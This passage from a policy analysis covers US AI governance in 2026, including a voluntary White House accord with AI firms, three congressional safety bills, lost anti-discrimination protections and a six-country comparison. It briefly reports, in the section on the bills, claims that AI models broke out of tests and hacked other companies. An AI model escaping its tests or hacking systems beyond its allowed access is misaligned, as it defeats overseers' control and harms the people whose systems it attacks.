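Trump responded to the incidents with an agreement that has no legal force. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally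 binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

In early December the companies gave themselves until the end of the month to form their monitoring teams and hire auditors, and until the end of January to have minimum standards for their controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Biden's order had required companies to report on their most powerful models, and by this measure the catastrophic-risk agenda had still not recovered what it lost in January 2025.

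### The bills of late 2026

The bills before Congress would go much further than Biden's order. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe large differences:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to forbid fully automated AI research.
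- The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, after tests by independent organisations.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mostly cite events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Don Beyer, another Democratic sponsor, mentions recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Those warnings are partly the catastrophic-risk camp's work, so advocacy deserves some credit. But many of the experts had given similar warnings since 2023, and the warnings gained force when models began to do some of what they described.

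The alliance between the camps probably did more to shape the bills than to get them introduced. Unions, consumer groups and other allies had fought the freeze on state laws in Trahan's June draft, and none of the December bills contains such a freeze. Republican support for states' rights also helped, since Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

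### Rights protections did not return

None of the federal steps of 2026 restored the rights protections that Trump had removed. CAISI's new agreements concern national security, and the June order cyber security. The September accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that hack other systems. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills are about dangerous frontier models and would do little for an applicant unfairly rejected by a bank's software.

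The three bills could help indirectly. None would override a state law against biased hiring software, and the SAFE AI Act might let people sue the developer of a model that stole or deleted their records. But even if Congress passed them, the bills would not bring back the federal instructions on discrimination.

While the administration was growing more worried about what AI could do to its computer networks, it was still working against the rights agenda. It had gone to court over Colorado's law on high-risk AI, and in February the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge concluded the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

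### The six places compared

The ratings of rivalry in this table are judgements from the public disputes in each place, since no study has measured it by country.

| Place | Rivalry | Change of government | Outside pressure | Rights agenda | Catastrophic-risk agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong | Republican president from January 2025 | Competition with China | Lost most federal action on discrimination; kept some rules for agencies' own use of AI | Lost companies' duty to report; kept voluntary testing, which grew in 2026 |
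| Britain | Moderate | Centre-left government from July 2024 | American dislike of AI regulation | Lost the institute's work on bias; kept smaller programmes elsewhere | Kept the institute; still had no law in late 2026 |
| France | Weak at home, but officials used arguments from abroad | Same president | American and Chinese lead in AI | Gained talk of inclusion in Paris but no new duties | Lost its central place at the summit |
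| EU | Moderate, with some cooperation | More right-wing Parliament from June 2024 | American threats and fear of falling behind | Lost time on high-risk rules, and the liability directive; kept most of the AI Act | Lost the liability directive; kept the duties on frontier models |
| Japan | Unknown, probably weaker | Same ruling party | American and Chinese lead in AI | Gained a law without penalties | Kept a safety institute; gained no binding duties |
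| South Korea | Unknown, probably weaker | New president in June 2025, after the law | American and Chinese lead in AI | Gained duties on high-impact AI | Kept a safety institute; gained some duties on very large models |

The first and fourth rows give the rivalry claim some support. The United States had the loudest quarrel and the largest losses, while the EU had a milder quarrel and kept most of its law. But a simpler reason for the difference is that Trump could revoke an executive order alone, whereas the EU had to amend a law. The United States also had the sharpest change of government.

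Both agendas gained something in South Korea, where the rivalry was probably weak. But both had also gained ground in the United States and the EU while the quarrel was at its height, so South Korea does little to support the claim.

The French row favours commercial interest and distrust of American dominance as explanations. The Japanese row weakly supports the fear of falling behind that Kraus describes. The British row is the hardest to assign, because Britain's institute fits displacement but its delayed law does not, and pressure from Washington could account for both.

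Six places are too few to support firm conclusions, and they did not act independently. France is bound by EU law and helped to weaken it, and the British government and the EU were both watching the United States. The causes are also hard to separate because, within four weeks in early 2025, Trump took office, DeepSeek's model unsettled the stock market, Vance spoke in Paris and Kyle renamed Britain's institute. Nobody can say how Britain would have acted after only one of the first three events.

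The American change in spring 2026 is easier to interpret because Mythos appeared while the president and the race with China stayed the same. But other pressures were also growing, including the approaching midterm elections and the demands of Bannon and his allies. Britain's renewed interest in regulation is not separate confirmation, because MPs were reacting to some of the same incidents as Congress.
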